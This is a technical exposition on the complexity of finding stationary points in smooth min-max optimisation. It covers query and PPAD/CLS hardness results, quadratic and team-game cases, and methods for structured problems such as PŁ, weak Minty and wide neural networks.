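In May 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni, with Andrea Celli and Alexandros Hollender, found a way to hide the map from the algorithm by adding a third type of gate, the oracle gate. If all its inputs are 0 or 1, its output must equal the value of a function 𝓛 that the algorithm can only query. If any input is ⊥, the output may be anything. In the circuit that locates a fixed point, oracle gates now supply the answers "raise" and "lower", so the algorithm can see the wiring but has to query 𝓛 to learn about the map. The 1989 query bound for fixed points therefore implies that solving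 a circuit with k nodes can take a number of queries exponential in k^(1/3).

They also replaced LinVI with a Brouwer-type problem. A smooth map F takes the unit cube to itself, and the task is to find a point z at which no coordinate of F(z) differs from z by more than 1/12. The new linking function is

H_v = Σᵢ (F(zᵢ) − zᵢ)·(yᵢᵛ − xᵢᵛ), where zᵢ is the midpoint of xᵢᵛ and yᵢᵛ.

When the target is 1, this pushes both players in the direction F(zᵢ) − zᵢ. If the players are close together at a stationary point in a copy with a good guess, zᵢ is an approximate fixed point of F. The gradient of f involves the derivatives of F, so the maps from 1989, which have kinks, do not work here. Bernasconi and colleagues instead built F from the circuit with oracle gates, with one coordinate for each node, so solving this problem also solves the circuit.

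Finally, computing f and its gradient must take few queries to 𝓛. The function 𝓛 is defined only at the corners of an N-dimensional cube, and ordinary interpolation between them could need all 2ᴺ corners. The proof instead uses a smooth function that equals 1/2 except at points within 1/3 of a corner in every coordinate. No point is that close to two corners, so one query is enough. An algorithm that found stationary points of f with few queries to f and its gradient would therefore solve the hidden problem with few queries to 𝓛, which is impossible.

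The resulting theorem concerns functions f on [0, 1]ᵈ × [0, 1]ᵈ with values between −1 and 1, where both f and its gradient are 1-Lipschitz. In the worst case, any algorithm that returns an ε-approximate first-order stationary point must query f or its gradient a number of times exponential in d, even when ε is inversely polynomial in d. Unlike the February result, this lower bound does not depend on whether PPAD contains hard problems.

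"Exponential" here means at least 2 to the power dᶜ for some constant c > 0. The sizes used in the proof give c ≈ 1/36. With a million variables per player, d^(1/36) is only about 1.5, so the bound is not useful at practical sizes. The bound for coupled constraints, 2ᵈ/(d + 1), is far stronger. The new theorem still shows that no algorithm can have a worst-case guarantee polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

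### What follows for methods and for particular problems

The bound applies to GDA with any step sizes, extragradient, optimistic GDA, momentum and every other method that uses only values and gradients. For each method, there is a smooth function on a hypercube for which it needs exponentially many queries or never finds a stationary point. Bernasconi and colleagues extended the argument to methods that query derivatives up to any fixed order, so second derivatives do not help either. A fast guarantee therefore requires a further assumption about f, such as concavity in y.

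The difficulty extends to stronger solution notions. Every local saddle point and local minimax point is first-order stationary, so an algorithm that does not use the fact that such a point exists cannot be guaranteed to find one quickly on every function that has one. The theorem does not settle how hard the search is when such a point is known to exist, because the hard functions may not have any. Approximate local min-max equilibria are also hard to find when δ is small, since they are stationary up to a change of tolerance. Global minimax points need not be stationary, so the theorem does not cover them.

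The theorem alone does not establish why GANs and adversarial systems are hard to train, although Bernasconi and Castiglioni present it as a more fundamental reason for that difficulty. The hard functions have a circuit built into their payoff, and nobody has shown that the loss of a typical GAN resembles them. A particular run may cycle simply because its step sizes were poorly chosen, as in the earlier examples with two variables.

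One gradient evaluation is enough to check a stationary point that a run has already found, no matter how hard it was to guarantee finding one. The theorem is therefore no reason to doubt such a point.

The query bound does not cover two kinds of problem. In the first, the tolerance is fixed, say at ε = 0.1, while the number of variables d grows. The bound does not rule out an algorithm that needs about d^(1/ε) queries, which for ε = 0.1 would be d¹⁰, polynomial but hardly practical. The second kind has few variables, and the construction behind the bound needs many. For one variable per player, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves a much weaker bound: deterministic algorithms need a number of queries at least proportional to 1/√ε, or about a thousand for ε = 10⁻⁶ if we ignore the constant.

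Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that finding stationary points over the hypercube is PPAD-hard even when f is a quadratic polynomial.

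## How simple a hard problem can be

The hard functions in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* contain a circuit of smooth switches. Two papers from June 2026 showed that the problem is still hard when the objective is a short polynomial. Having only a few variables avoids the hardness at ordinary precision, but not at very high precision.

### Quadratic objectives

If f has degree 1, each variable simply goes to one end of its range. The next simplest functions are quadratic:

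f(x, y) = x·Px + x·Ay − y·Qy + b·x + c·y.

If neither x·Px nor y·Qy curves downward in any direction, f is convex-concave and the problem is easy. Without that condition, finding a first-order stationary point under product constraints is PPAD-complete. Bernasconi and colleagues proved the hardness on the hypercube, and Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) independently proved a similar result in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*. In both proofs, 1/ε grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

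The quadratic in a hard problem can be multilinear, which means that no variable is multiplied by itself. Bernasconi and colleagues showed that such a problem can be hard even when each variable appears in at most three products. With 1,000 variables per player, the function then has at most 3,000 products and fits in a small file.

A few gradient queries are enough to determine a quadratic, so the exponential query bound cannot extend to these functions, and the difficulty is purely computational.

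The topological obstacle to stable convergence also first appears at degree 2. Soleymani and colleagues proved that it cannot occur for functions of degree 1 on a box, and their quadratic example has three variables per player. A user could solve that example by hand, whereas the PPAD result concerns problems of unbounded size.

### Replacing the switches with priorities

Bernasconi and colleagues first reduced the February construction to a polynomial of degree 3. They kept its PureCircuit instance and its linear variational inequality (LinVI) with m variables. As before, the squared distance q_u between the players' variables at node u encodes that node's bit, with a threshold near 3m. The smooth switches applied to these distances are not polynomials, so the new proof replaces them with extra variables for the minimiser.

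For a NOR gate with inputs u and v and output w, the payoff contains

p_u(3m − q_u) + p_v(3m − q_v) + δ s_w(p_u + p_v − 1/2) + δ² s_w H_w.

Here p_u, p_v and s_w are the new variables, all between 0 and 1. H_w is the linking function built from LinVI, and δ is very small. The powers of δ determine the order in which the variables settle.

The slope in p_u is 3m − q_u + δs_w. The minimiser sets p_u to 0 when q_u is clearly below 3m, because the slope is then positive, and to 1 when q_u is clearly above 3m. The term δs_w can change this choice only when q_u is within about δ of 3m, and the node then counts as ⊥.

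The slope in s_w is δ(p_u + p_v − 1/2) + δ²H_w. If both inputs are 0, the first term is −δ/2 and the minimiser sets s_w to 1. If either input is 1, the first term is at least δ/2 and the minimiser sets s_w to 0, as the NOR rule requires. A PURIFY gate works the same way, with one output switching when p_u passes 1/4 and the other when it passes 3/4. Since p_u cannot be close to both thresholds, at least one output is always a clear 0 or 1.

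All this fails if δ²H_w outweighs δ/2. That is a real risk, because H_w sums contributions from n copies of the node's variables, each with a different guess at the disturbance from later gates. The proof needs n to be at least of order 1/δ² so that enough guesses are good. If H_w grew in proportion to n, δ²H_w would be far larger than δ.

The main new step is the bound that resolves this conflict. The linking function pulls the players apart very weakly because its weight is only δ². In all but about two copies, the distance between them is at most proportional to δ² divided by the error of the guess. Adding these distances over evenly spaced guesses gives roughly δ²n log n, so H_w grows only logarithmically once δ²n is fixed. The guesses are easier than in the February proof because they only have to cover the range of p_u, the source of the disturbance, which lies between 0 and 1.

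LinVI matters here because its linking function is quadratic, and multiplying it by s_w gives a polynomial of degree 3. The Brouwer-type map used for the query bound would give a more complicated function.

Anagnostides and colleagues built their gates differently. In their NOR gate, the maximiser spreads one unit of probability over three options. Two of them give a large payoff if an input is on, and the third turns the output on. The large coefficient on the first two options serves the same purpose as the small δ.

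### From degree 3 to degree 2

The translation from cubic to quadratic functions has to be approximate, because an exact one is unlikely to be simple. A quadratic with rational coefficients always has a stationary point with rational coordinates, but a cubic may not. For example, if the minimiser chooses x between 0 and 1 to reduce x³/3 − x/2, the only stationary point is 1/√2, which is irrational.

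It starts from an identity that turns every product of three variables into cubes:

6abc = (a + b + c)³ − (a + b)³ − (a + c)³ − (b + c)³ + a³ + b³ + c³.

After scaling, each cube has the form θ³ with θ between 0 and 1. Bernasconi and colleagues replace θ³ with

Σ (6i/r²)(θ − i/r) zᵢ, for i = 1 to r,

where the maximiser controls the r helper variables zᵢ, each between 0 and 1. The maximiser sets zᵢ to 1 if θ exceeds i/r and to 0 if θ is smaller. The slope in θ is then the sum of the weights 6i/r² that are switched on.

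With r = 10 and θ = 0.55, for instance, the first five helpers are on, which gives a slope of 0.06 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 0.9. The slope of θ³ is 3 × 0.55² = 0.9075. The error can be larger at other values of θ, but it is never more than 3/r, so with a thousand helpers it is at most 0.003. Stationarity depends only on slopes, so a stationary point of the new function gives an approximate stationary point of the old one.

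Anagnostides and colleagues use tangent lines for the same purpose. On the interval from 0 to 1, θ³ is convex, so at each point it equals the highest of its tangents. A maximiser choosing from a fine grid of tangents picks one that touches the curve near θ, so its slope is nearly the curve's slope at θ. For negative cubic terms, the minimiser chooses the tangent instead.

The same trick does not make plain minimisation hard, because minimisation is hard only at exponentially small tolerances, and reducing the error of 3/r to that level would require exponentially many helpers.

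To remove squares, the proof replaces x² with x·x′ and forces x′ to match x, using a device adapted from *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2025). In simplified form, the payoff gains a term Λ(x′ − x)(ỹ − 1/2), where Λ is large and the maximiser controls ỹ. If x′ is larger than x, the maximiser raises ỹ to 1, and the minimiser then gains by lowering x′. This works because the minimiser controls both x and x′, and the maximiser only punishes differences between them. A payoff could not make one player imitate the other, as the previous section explained.

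A variable that appears in many products gets one copy per product, and the copies are linked in a chain. Each copy appears in one original product and at most two links, which gives the limit of three.

Keeping the formula simple makes the problem much larger. For a LinVI instance with 10 variables, a circuit with 10 nodes and a generous LinVI tolerance of 1, the parameters in Bernasconi and colleagues' proof give about 4 × 10⁵⁵ variables per player and a tolerance near 10⁻²⁵³, even before the step to degree 2. The theorem therefore does not show that a particular quadratic with a thousand variables is hard.

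### Team games

Multilinear functions arise naturally in team zero-sum games, such as the card game bridge. The two teams have opposite interests, and everyone on a team receives the same payoff, but each member chooses a strategy independently. If a team could coordinate its random choices perfectly, it would act as a single player.

Suppose two smugglers each take the north or the south road, and two patrols each watch one road. The patrols score one point for every smuggler–patrol pair on the same road, plus one point if the smugglers take different roads. The patrols want a high score and the smugglers a low one.

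If both smugglers always go north, the patrols will too, and the score is 4. If each smuggler tosses a coin, each of the four pairs meets half the time and the smugglers separate half the time, so the score averages 2.5. If the patrols also toss coins, no one can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The smugglers would do better to share one coin and always travel together, which gives an average of 2 whatever the patrols do, but a team game does not allow a shared coin.

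Let x₁ and x₂ be the smugglers' probabilities of going north, and y₁ and y₂ the patrols'. The average score is a multilinear polynomial in these four numbers. Its first-order stationary points are exactly the Nash equilibria, because each person's average payoff is linear in their own probability. The term −2x₁x₂, which comes from the point awarded for travelling separately, makes the score nonconvex for the smugglers as a team.

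Anagnostides and colleagues completed the following classification. The number of possible actions may grow, even when the number of players does not.

| Players on each team | Difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | Polynomial time | Exact |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | Exponentially small ε |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | Inverse-polynomial ε |

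In the middle row, the lone opponent's payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so its best reply is easy to compute. According to Hollender and colleagues, the proof that this case belongs to CLS uses a smoothed version of the worst-case value φ, which the team of players can reduce step by step, as in ordinary minimisation. With two opponents who depend on each other, even computing φ means solving a nonconcave problem.

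The interaction between teammates matters more than their number. In the smuggling game, the score contains no product y₁y₂, because the patrols gain nothing directly from being together or apart. Hollender and colleagues proved that games of this kind whose payoff is a sum of games between pairs are CLS-complete at exponentially small ε, for any number of players. If the patrols also scored a point for choosing the same road, the product y₁y₂ would appear. The smuggling game would still be easy, but the general class of games with such terms on both sides is PPAD-complete.

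This answered a question that Cai and Daskalakis had left open in 2011, when they proved PPAD-hardness for three teams. Bernasconi and colleagues use the sparse quadratic to need only two players per team. Each variable shares a product with at most one other variable of its own team, so a team's variables can be split into two groups with no products inside either group. One player then represents each group by naming a variable and choosing 0 or 1 for it. An added hide-and-seek game rewards opponents for guessing which variable the player will name, so the player has to name all the variables in its group about equally often.

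Anagnostides and colleagues offer their theorem to explain an earlier finding that some natural learning algorithms fail to converge in two-against-two games. The explanation is more convincing for games with many actions. When each player has only a few actions, a direct search over the probabilities can find an approximate equilibrium, so a failure to converge comes from the algorithm rather than the difficulty of the problem.

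### One variable per player

Finding a stationary point is very fast when there is a single variable and no opponent. If the slope is negative at 0 and positive at 1, it must be zero somewhere in between, and each query of the slope at the midpoint halves the interval to search. For a function with smoothness constant L = 100, about 73 queries reach a tolerance of 10⁻²⁰.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that nothing comparable exists once there is an opponent who also controls one variable. For every deterministic algorithm, there is a function on the unit square, with L at most 100, for which the algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε queries to find an approximate fixed point of projected GDA.

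The proof uses a path hidden in a large square of side N, where the minimiser moves horizontally and the maximiser vertically. Away from the path, f equals x − y plus a constant, so the minimiser moves left and the maximiser moves down, towards the bottom-left corner. That corner would be stationary if the path did not start there. The path runs right and up through the square, and f is defined along it so that the only approximate stationary points lie at its far end.

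A query away from the path reveals almost nothing about where the path goes, so an adversary can answer the algorithm's queries before deciding where the path turns. Each query uses up at most about one row and one column, so the adversary can keep two endpoints possible until the number of queries is proportional to N. Shrinking the square to side 1 turns a tolerance of 0.01 into ε = 0.01/N², which gives the bound of order 1/√ε.

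The constants in the proof are small, so the bound is only about 40 queries at ε = 10⁻⁸, but it rises to about 40 million at ε = 10⁻²⁰. If ε limits each player's first-order gain instead of the length of a GDA step, the same construction and scaling give a bound of order ε^(−1/3).

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the problem is CLS-hard when the algorithm can read the code of f. They start from a version of End-of-a-Line in which a computable quantity increases along every path. They place the vertices on the diagonal of the square in order of this quantity, so every arrow can run right and then up. Where two paths cross, a local detour reconnects them without creating a new endpoint. The square has to hold exponentially many vertices, so the tolerance is exponentially small. Therefore, no algorithm can run in time polynomial in the number of digits of precision unless every problem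 in CLS can be solved in polynomial time.

A user with two variables can search a grid at ordinary precision. If L = 1, a grid of about 4.5 million points is certain to contain one that a GDA step of size 1 moves by at most 0.001, and a computer can check that many points quickly. Each further digit multiplies the number of points by 100, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ takes about 4.5 × 10¹² points, which is a lot of computation, and a tolerance of 10⁻²⁰ is infeasible. Few applications need that many digits. The hardness result matters mainly to someone who wants a method as fast as repeatedly halving an interval.

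### The hardness results together

The table covers the search for first-order stationary points of smooth functions. The first two rows allow coupled constraints, and the others assume that each player's variables lie in a fixed box. "Code" means that the algorithm has the formula or program for f, and "queries" means that it can only obtain values and gradients of f.

| Objective | Variables per player | Precision | Access | Result |
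|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, coupled constraints | d, growing | Inverse-polynomial | Code | PPAD-complete |
| General, coupled constraints | d, growing | Inverse-polynomial | Queries | At least 2ᵈ/(d + 1) queries |
| General | d, growing | Inverse-polynomial | Code | PPAD-complete |
| General | d, growing | Inverse-polynomial | Queries | Exponential in a small power of d |
| Quadratic, multilinear, at most three products per variable | d, growing | Inverse-polynomial | Code | PPAD-complete |
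| Quadratic | d, growing | Any | Queries | 2d + 1 gradient queries are enough |
| Quadratic, multilinear, no products of two y variables | d, growing | Exponentially small | Code | CLS-complete |
| General | 1 | Exponentially small | Code | CLS-hard |
| General | 1 | ε | Queries, deterministic | At least order 1/√ε queries |

A user who needs only two or three digits may have a practical method for the problems that the precision column lists as exponentially small. For those with inverse-polynomial precision, settling for a moderately accurate answer does not restore a general guarantee.

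### Open cases

The PPAD results require ε to shrink as the problem grows, so they do not cover a fixed tolerance such as 0.01. For ordinary two-player games, where the players' interests need not be opposed, Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that reaching even a small fixed tolerance takes quasi-polynomial time, under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. With N actions, the running time is roughly N to the power log N, or about 10³⁰ steps for N = 1,000 if we ignore constants. Anagnostides and colleagues list extending this result to team games with a constant number of players as an important open question.

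The exact difficulty of the problem with one variable per player is also open. It belongs to PPAD and is at least as hard as every problem in CLS, but Kalavasis and colleagues did not prove that it belongs to CLS. Their construction can only encode paths that run right and up, and a general End-of-a-Line instance has no quantity that orders its vertices this way. The PPAD-hardness proofs for product constraints do not apply here because they need a growing number of variables. There is also a gap between the query bound and plain grid search, which takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, and the bound does not cover randomised algorithms.

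## Recognising problems that can be solved, and weaker targets for the rest

The hardness theorems concern the worst functions in a broad class, and many practical problems have structure that those functions lack. Some structures make the maximiser's problem easy, so a method can compute φ and lower it. Others ensure that following the two players' gradients leads towards a solution. A user who can't show that a problem has either kind of structure has to accept a slower method or a weaker target.

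### Convex-concave problems

A convex-concave f is the best case, since extragradient finds a global solution in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, and we can verify the solution by computing the duality gap. For a small problem that needs many digits of accuracy, Bernasconi and colleagues cite methods whose number of queries is polynomial in d and log(1/ε).

Computing the eigenvalues of f_xx and f_yy at random pairs (x, y) tests whether f is convex in x and concave in y. A single negative eigenvalue of f_xx or positive eigenvalue of f_yy shows that it is not. Proving that it is usually means writing f as a sum of terms that are each convex in x and concave in y.

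### Problems that are concave in y

If f is concave in y but not convex in x, computing φ(x) is a convex problem. But minimising φ globally is as hard as global minimisation in general, so a realistic target is an x from which φ has no first-order descent. Problems in which the opponent only reweights data, such as the fair classification example, have this structure because f is linear in the weights.

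Jin and colleagues analysed a simple method for this case, gradient descent with a max-oracle. The oracle is any procedure that returns a reply yₜ whose value f(xₜ, yₜ) is within e of φ(xₜ). The minimiser then takes the step

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η f_x(xₜ, yₜ),

and at the end the method returns one of the visited x, chosen at random.

The slope of φ is a poor measure of progress here because φ can have kinks. For (x − y)² on the unit square, φ is lowest at x = 1/2, but its slope is −1.02 at x = 0.49 and 1.02 at x = 0.51. The Moreau envelope smooths out the kink:

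φ_λ(x) = min over x′ of φ(x′) + ‖x − x′‖²/(2λ).

If f is L-smooth, adding (L/2)‖x‖² makes it convex in x for every y. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ(x) + (L/2)‖x‖² is also convex, and the envelope is therefore smooth for every λ below 1/L. If the envelope's gradient at x has length ε, then x is within λε of a point where φ is stationary to within ε. In the example, with L = 4 and λ = 1/8, the envelope's slope is 0.08 at x = 0.51 and 0.008 at x = 0.501.

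Let G be the Lipschitz constant of f and Δ the amount by which the envelope at the start exceeds the minimum of φ. With the best constant step size, the theorem bounds the expected squared length of the envelope's gradient after T steps by

4G√(LΔ/(T + 1)) + 4Le.

If G = L = Δ = 1, reducing the length to 0.1 takes about 640,000 steps and an oracle error of at most 0.00125. If the oracle's error is 0.01, the bound on the length never falls below 0.2, no matter how many steps the method runs. The proof does not use concavity, which matters only because it reduces the computation the oracle needs. The method therefore also works when the opponent has a short list of possible best replies, as in the unit-square problem.

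Other algorithms are faster. According to the survey of rates in Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, the best ones reach a nearly stationary x in about 1/ε³ gradient evaluations, or 1/ε⁶ if the gradients are noisy. For ε = 0.01, that is a million evaluations, or a trillion with noise, ignoring constants. Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) proved in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that these rates are essentially the best possible for algorithms that change a coordinate only after an earlier gradient was nonzero in it.

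Strong concavity in y helps a great deal when gradients are noisy. Let κ be L divided by the smallest downward curvature in y. In *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Zhang, Wu and Yang (2026) proved a lower bound of order κ/ε⁴, which known methods match in both κ and ε.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition is weaker than strong concavity. It holds in y with constant μ > 0 if, for every pair,

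½‖f_y(x, y)‖² ≥ μ(φ(x) − f(x, y)).

Every stationary y is then a global best reply, even if f is not concave. For example, −y² − 3 sin²(y) curves upwards in places but satisfies the condition with μ = 0.17.

Rearranging the inequality gives an upper bound on the worst-case value:

φ(x) ≤ f(x, y) + ‖f_y(x, y)‖²/(2μ).

With μ = 0.17 and a slope of 0.01 in y, the reply's value is within 0.0003 of the best possible. This certificate requires only one gradient evaluation, but the user has to know a valid μ. Sampling can show that a proposed μ is invalid, and finding a single local maximum that is not global shows that no positive μ is valid.

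If only the maximiser's side satisfies the condition, GDA with a large step-size ratio γ approximately follows the slope of φ. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, worked out how well it can do when the user fixes γ and a non-increasing sequence of step sizes in advance. With κ = L/μ and noise variance σ², and ignoring other constants, the number of steps in the worst case is of order

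κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴.

This holds for both simultaneous and alternating updates. A variant called Smoothed-AGDA, which keeps x close to a slowly moving copy of itself, needs only about κ/ε² + κ²σ²/ε⁴. If κ = 100, the first term is 100 times smaller and the second is 10,000 times smaller.

The first term comes from the ratio γ. Ha proved that GDA can fail to find a stationary point of φ if γ grows more slowly than κ². When γ is at least of order κ², the minimiser's steps are at most of order 1/(κ²L), so x moves slowly. The second term arises because noise in y has a lasting effect on x. These are worst-case results, so a tuned GDA run may still do well on an easier function.

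If both players satisfy a PŁ condition, every first-order stationary point is a saddle point and a global minimax point. Yang, Kiyavash and He proved that under this condition alternating GDA converges to such a point at a geometric rate, if one exists, when the ratio of the step sizes, γ, is 18κ² (1,800 for κ = 10).

Without the large ratio, GDA can fail to converge. *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) constructs a function f of two variables that satisfies both conditions and whose only stationary point is a saddle at the origin. Near the origin, f is about 0.127x² + xy − 0.127y², and the flow of GDA with γ = 1 spirals inwards. Further out, the level curves of f bend so that the flow preserves the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates, measured on axes rotated by 22.5°, and runs that start there follow closed loops forever.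 A second version of f is strongly convex in x and still has such loops.

The PŁ conditions ensure that each player makes progress while the other is held fixed. When both move at similar speeds, each keeps changing the function the other is optimising. Mourrat proved that runs starting close enough to the saddle point converge. The counterexample is for the continuous flow. Mourrat expects it to extend to GDA with finite steps but leaves the proof to later work.

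When each player has one variable and the domain is a closed box, the two-sided condition holds if f_xx is positive wherever f_x = 0 and f_yy is negative wherever f_y = 0.

### The weak Minty condition

Another kind of structure concerns the direction of the joint gradient. Write z for the pair (x, y) and let F(z) = (f_x, −f_y), so that GDA with γ = 1 moves in the direction −F(z). The Minty condition requires a point z* such that F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z. GDA's direction then never points away from z*, which must be a saddle point. The weak Minty condition allows a limited violation:

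F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ −r‖F(z)‖² for every z, where z* is stationary.

A version of extragradient with a long trial step and a shorter actual step handles this case when there are no constraints:

z̄ = z − F(z)/L

next z = z − F(z̄)/(2L)

The trial step has length ‖F(z)‖/L, so F(z̄) differs from F(z) by at most ‖F(z)‖, and therefore F(z̄)·F(z) ≥ ½‖F(z̄)‖². Combining this with the condition at z̄ shows that each step lowers the squared distance to z* by at least

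(1/L)(1/(4L) − r)‖F(z̄)‖².

If r is below 1/(4L), the trial points must eventually have small gradients. For r = 1/(8L) and a starting distance D, one of the first 8L²D²/ε² trial points has a gradient of length at most ε. With L = D = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 80,000 steps. Making the actual steps shorter extends the method to any r below 1/(2L).

The method finds only a first-order stationary point, which may be a false solution. For f(x, y) = xy + 0.05y², the condition holds at the origin with r = 0.1, well below 1/(4L) ≈ 0.24. The method converges to the origin, but y = 0 is the maximiser's worst reply to x = 0.

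Dong and colleagues point out that the condition is demanding because it ties the gradient everywhere to one solution. The user also cannot check it without a candidate for z*. Once a run produces one, the user can show that the guarantee does not apply there by finding a single z that violates the inequality for every r below 1/(2L).

### Hidden convexity in neural networks

When both players are neural networks, f may be convex-concave in the networks' outputs but not in their weights. Suppose f(x, y) = ℓ(u(x), v(y)), where ℓ is strongly convex in u and strongly concave in v. The gradient in x is the transposed Jacobian of u times the gradient of ℓ in u. If the Jacobian always lets the weights move the outputs in every direction, f satisfies a PŁ condition in x with constant μσ², where μ is the strong convexity constant of ℓ and σ is the Jacobian's smallest singular value.

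This argument fails if σ reaches zero. For example, if ℓ = (u − 1)² and u = x², the point x = 0 is stationary because the derivative of x² is zero there, but ℓ is smallest at u = 1.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, found conditions under which σ stays away from zero throughout training. Their theorem requires that

- the loss is a strongly convex function of the first network's outputs, minus a strongly convex function of the second's, plus a term bilinear in the two;
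- each network has one hidden layer and a smooth activation function;
- each hidden layer has at least about μ²n³/d units, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs;
- the initial weights are Gaussian, and the product of the two layers' standard deviations is at most of order 1/√(d × width);
- the training inputs have length 1 and are spread over all directions, with n at least d;
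- a saddle point exists.

With high probability, alternating GDA then converges to a global saddle point at a geometric rate. In the proof, random initialisation gives a well-conditioned Jacobian, which stays well conditioned within some distance of the starting weights. A weighted sum of the two players' gaps shrinks geometrically, which limits the total length of the path. If the networks are wide enough, the path is too short to leave the region where the Jacobian is well conditioned.

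The theorem requires networks far wider than those used in practice. For 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, n³/d is about 3 × 10¹¹ hidden units, ignoring μ², constants and logarithms. Even 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each require about ten million. The proof also makes the initial gap small, so the run starts fairly close to an equilibrium. The theorem shows that random initialisation and width can remove the obstacles to convergence, but it doesn't explain why networks of ordinary size train well.

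Standard adversarial training does not have this form, because the attacker's perturbation passes through the network that the defender is training. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cover a related problem in which both networks are fixed and random, and each player chooses the input to one of them. For a regularised bilinear loss, alternating GDA again reaches an approximate saddle point with high probability.

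### Game-stationary points and the exponential lower bound

A first-order stationary point of an unconstrained problem is also called a game-stationary point. Dong and colleagues' method finds one in about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, which seems to conflict with the exponential lower bound of Bernasconi and colleagues.

The method turns the game into a single minimisation. For a constant p > L, let

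g(x, y) = max over v of [f(x, v) − (p/2)‖v − y‖²] − f(x, y).

This is what the maximiser can gain by moving from y if it pays a quadratic price for the distance. The gain is never negative, and it is zero exactly when f_y = 0. The bracket is strongly concave in v, so it is easy to maximise. The method then runs gradient descent in both x and y on

P(x, y) = f(x, y) + ρ g(x, y),

where a large ρ forces y to be nearly stationary. Because every step lowers P, the method cannot cycle.

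A stationary point of P may not be a stationary point of f unless f satisfies further conditions. Dong and colleagues assume that the pairs with low P stay within a bounded region, and that f_y changes at no less than some minimum rate as y moves near its stationary points. If f is twice continuously differentiable, the second assumption holds when f_yy is invertible at those points. In a test with 30 variables, the method converged after 9,910 gradient evaluations, while GDA diverged at all three ratios tried. But f_yy had eigenvalues 1 and −1 at the limit, so the maximiser could still increase f.

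The lower bound applies to functions on a box, whereas this theorem has no constraints on x or y. Without constraints, stationarity means a zero gradient, regardless of which player minimises and which maximises. If f is bounded below, plain gradient descent on f in both variables therefore finds such a point in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2020) makes a similar point to show how little this target can mean. On a box, the players' roles affect the conditions at the boundary, because at an upper limit the minimiser's slope may be negative and the maximiser's may be positive.

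Some problems remain hard without constraints because f may be unbounded. To convert a box problem into an unconstrained one, we can extend f smoothly beyond the box, add a large multiple of x's squared distance from its box, and subtract the same multiple of y's. Every approximate stationary point of the new function lies close to one of the original problem, so the exponential lower bound also applies to unconstrained problems.

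The new functions satisfy the bounded-region assumption with moderate constants. So for the hard ones, the assumption about f_y must either fail or hold only with exponentially bad constants. Those constants affect the number of steps through ρ. For example, the theorem may require ρ to grow like 1/s², where s is the largest slope in y at which the assumption still holds. If s were 2⁻⁵⁰, ρ and the bound on the number of steps would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰. The rate of 1/ε² is correct for each function that meets the assumptions, but no single polynomial in d and 1/ε bounds the number of steps for all smooth functions.

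### A method that always ends at a first-order solution

*STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) introduced STON'R, a method that cannot cycle on a box, except in degenerate cases. A variable is called satisfied if the player who controls it cannot improve to first order by changing it alone. STON'R starts with every variable at 0 and tries to satisfy them one at a time. While it moves one variable, it keeps the earlier ones satisfied, either by holding them at a boundary or by adjusting them so that their slopes stay at zero. If it reaches a boundary, it may have to go back to an earlier variable.

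For example, consider

f(x, y) = (x − ½)(y − ½) − 0.1(x − ½)² + 0.1(y − ½)² on the unit square.

The only first-order stationary point is (½, ½), and GDA spirals away from it at every step size when γ = 1. STON'R starts at (0, 0) and does the following:

1. It raises x to 1, where the upper limit stops the minimiser.
2. It raises y to 0.6. The minimiser's slope is now zero, and raising y further would make it want to lower x.
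3. It lowers x and y together, keeping the minimiser's slope at zero, until the maximiser's slope is also zero at (½, ½).

The proof of convergence uses the same parity argument as End-of-a-Line. STON'R can change direction at only finitely many points. Each has at most one predecessor and one successor, and the starting corner has no predecessor. The path therefore cannot return to an earlier point, and it can end only at a solution. The obstacle that Soleymani and colleagues found for continuous update rules does not apply to STON'R, because it follows one path from one corner.

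In tests on two functions of two variables, STON'R reached the solution of both from a distant corner. GDA, extragradient, optimistic GDA and follow-the-ridge each failed on at least one function when started far away.

The theorem gives a finite bound on the running time but not a polynomial one, and the path may be extremely long. The exponential lower bound also covers methods that use second derivatives, as STON'R does. STON'R can also return false solutions, as in the example, where each player has made its worst possible choice given the other's.

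### Restricting the opponent

A real opponent has limited computing power. Fiez and colleagues therefore replace the best possible reply with the best reply that a known set of algorithms can find. Let A₁(x), …, A_k(x) be the outputs of k algorithms that each start afresh for every x. The minimiser lowers

max over i of f(x, A_i(x)).

If each output varies smoothly with x, the minimiser's objective is a maximum of k smooth functions, and descent on it cannot cycle. The minimiser differentiates through the opponent's algorithm, so the gradient includes the effect of x on the opponent's reply. Stochastic gradient descent finds a nearly stationary x in about 1/ε⁴ steps. If the algorithms are deterministic, a different method needs about 1/ε³ gradient evaluations, or 1/ε² times a polynomial in k.

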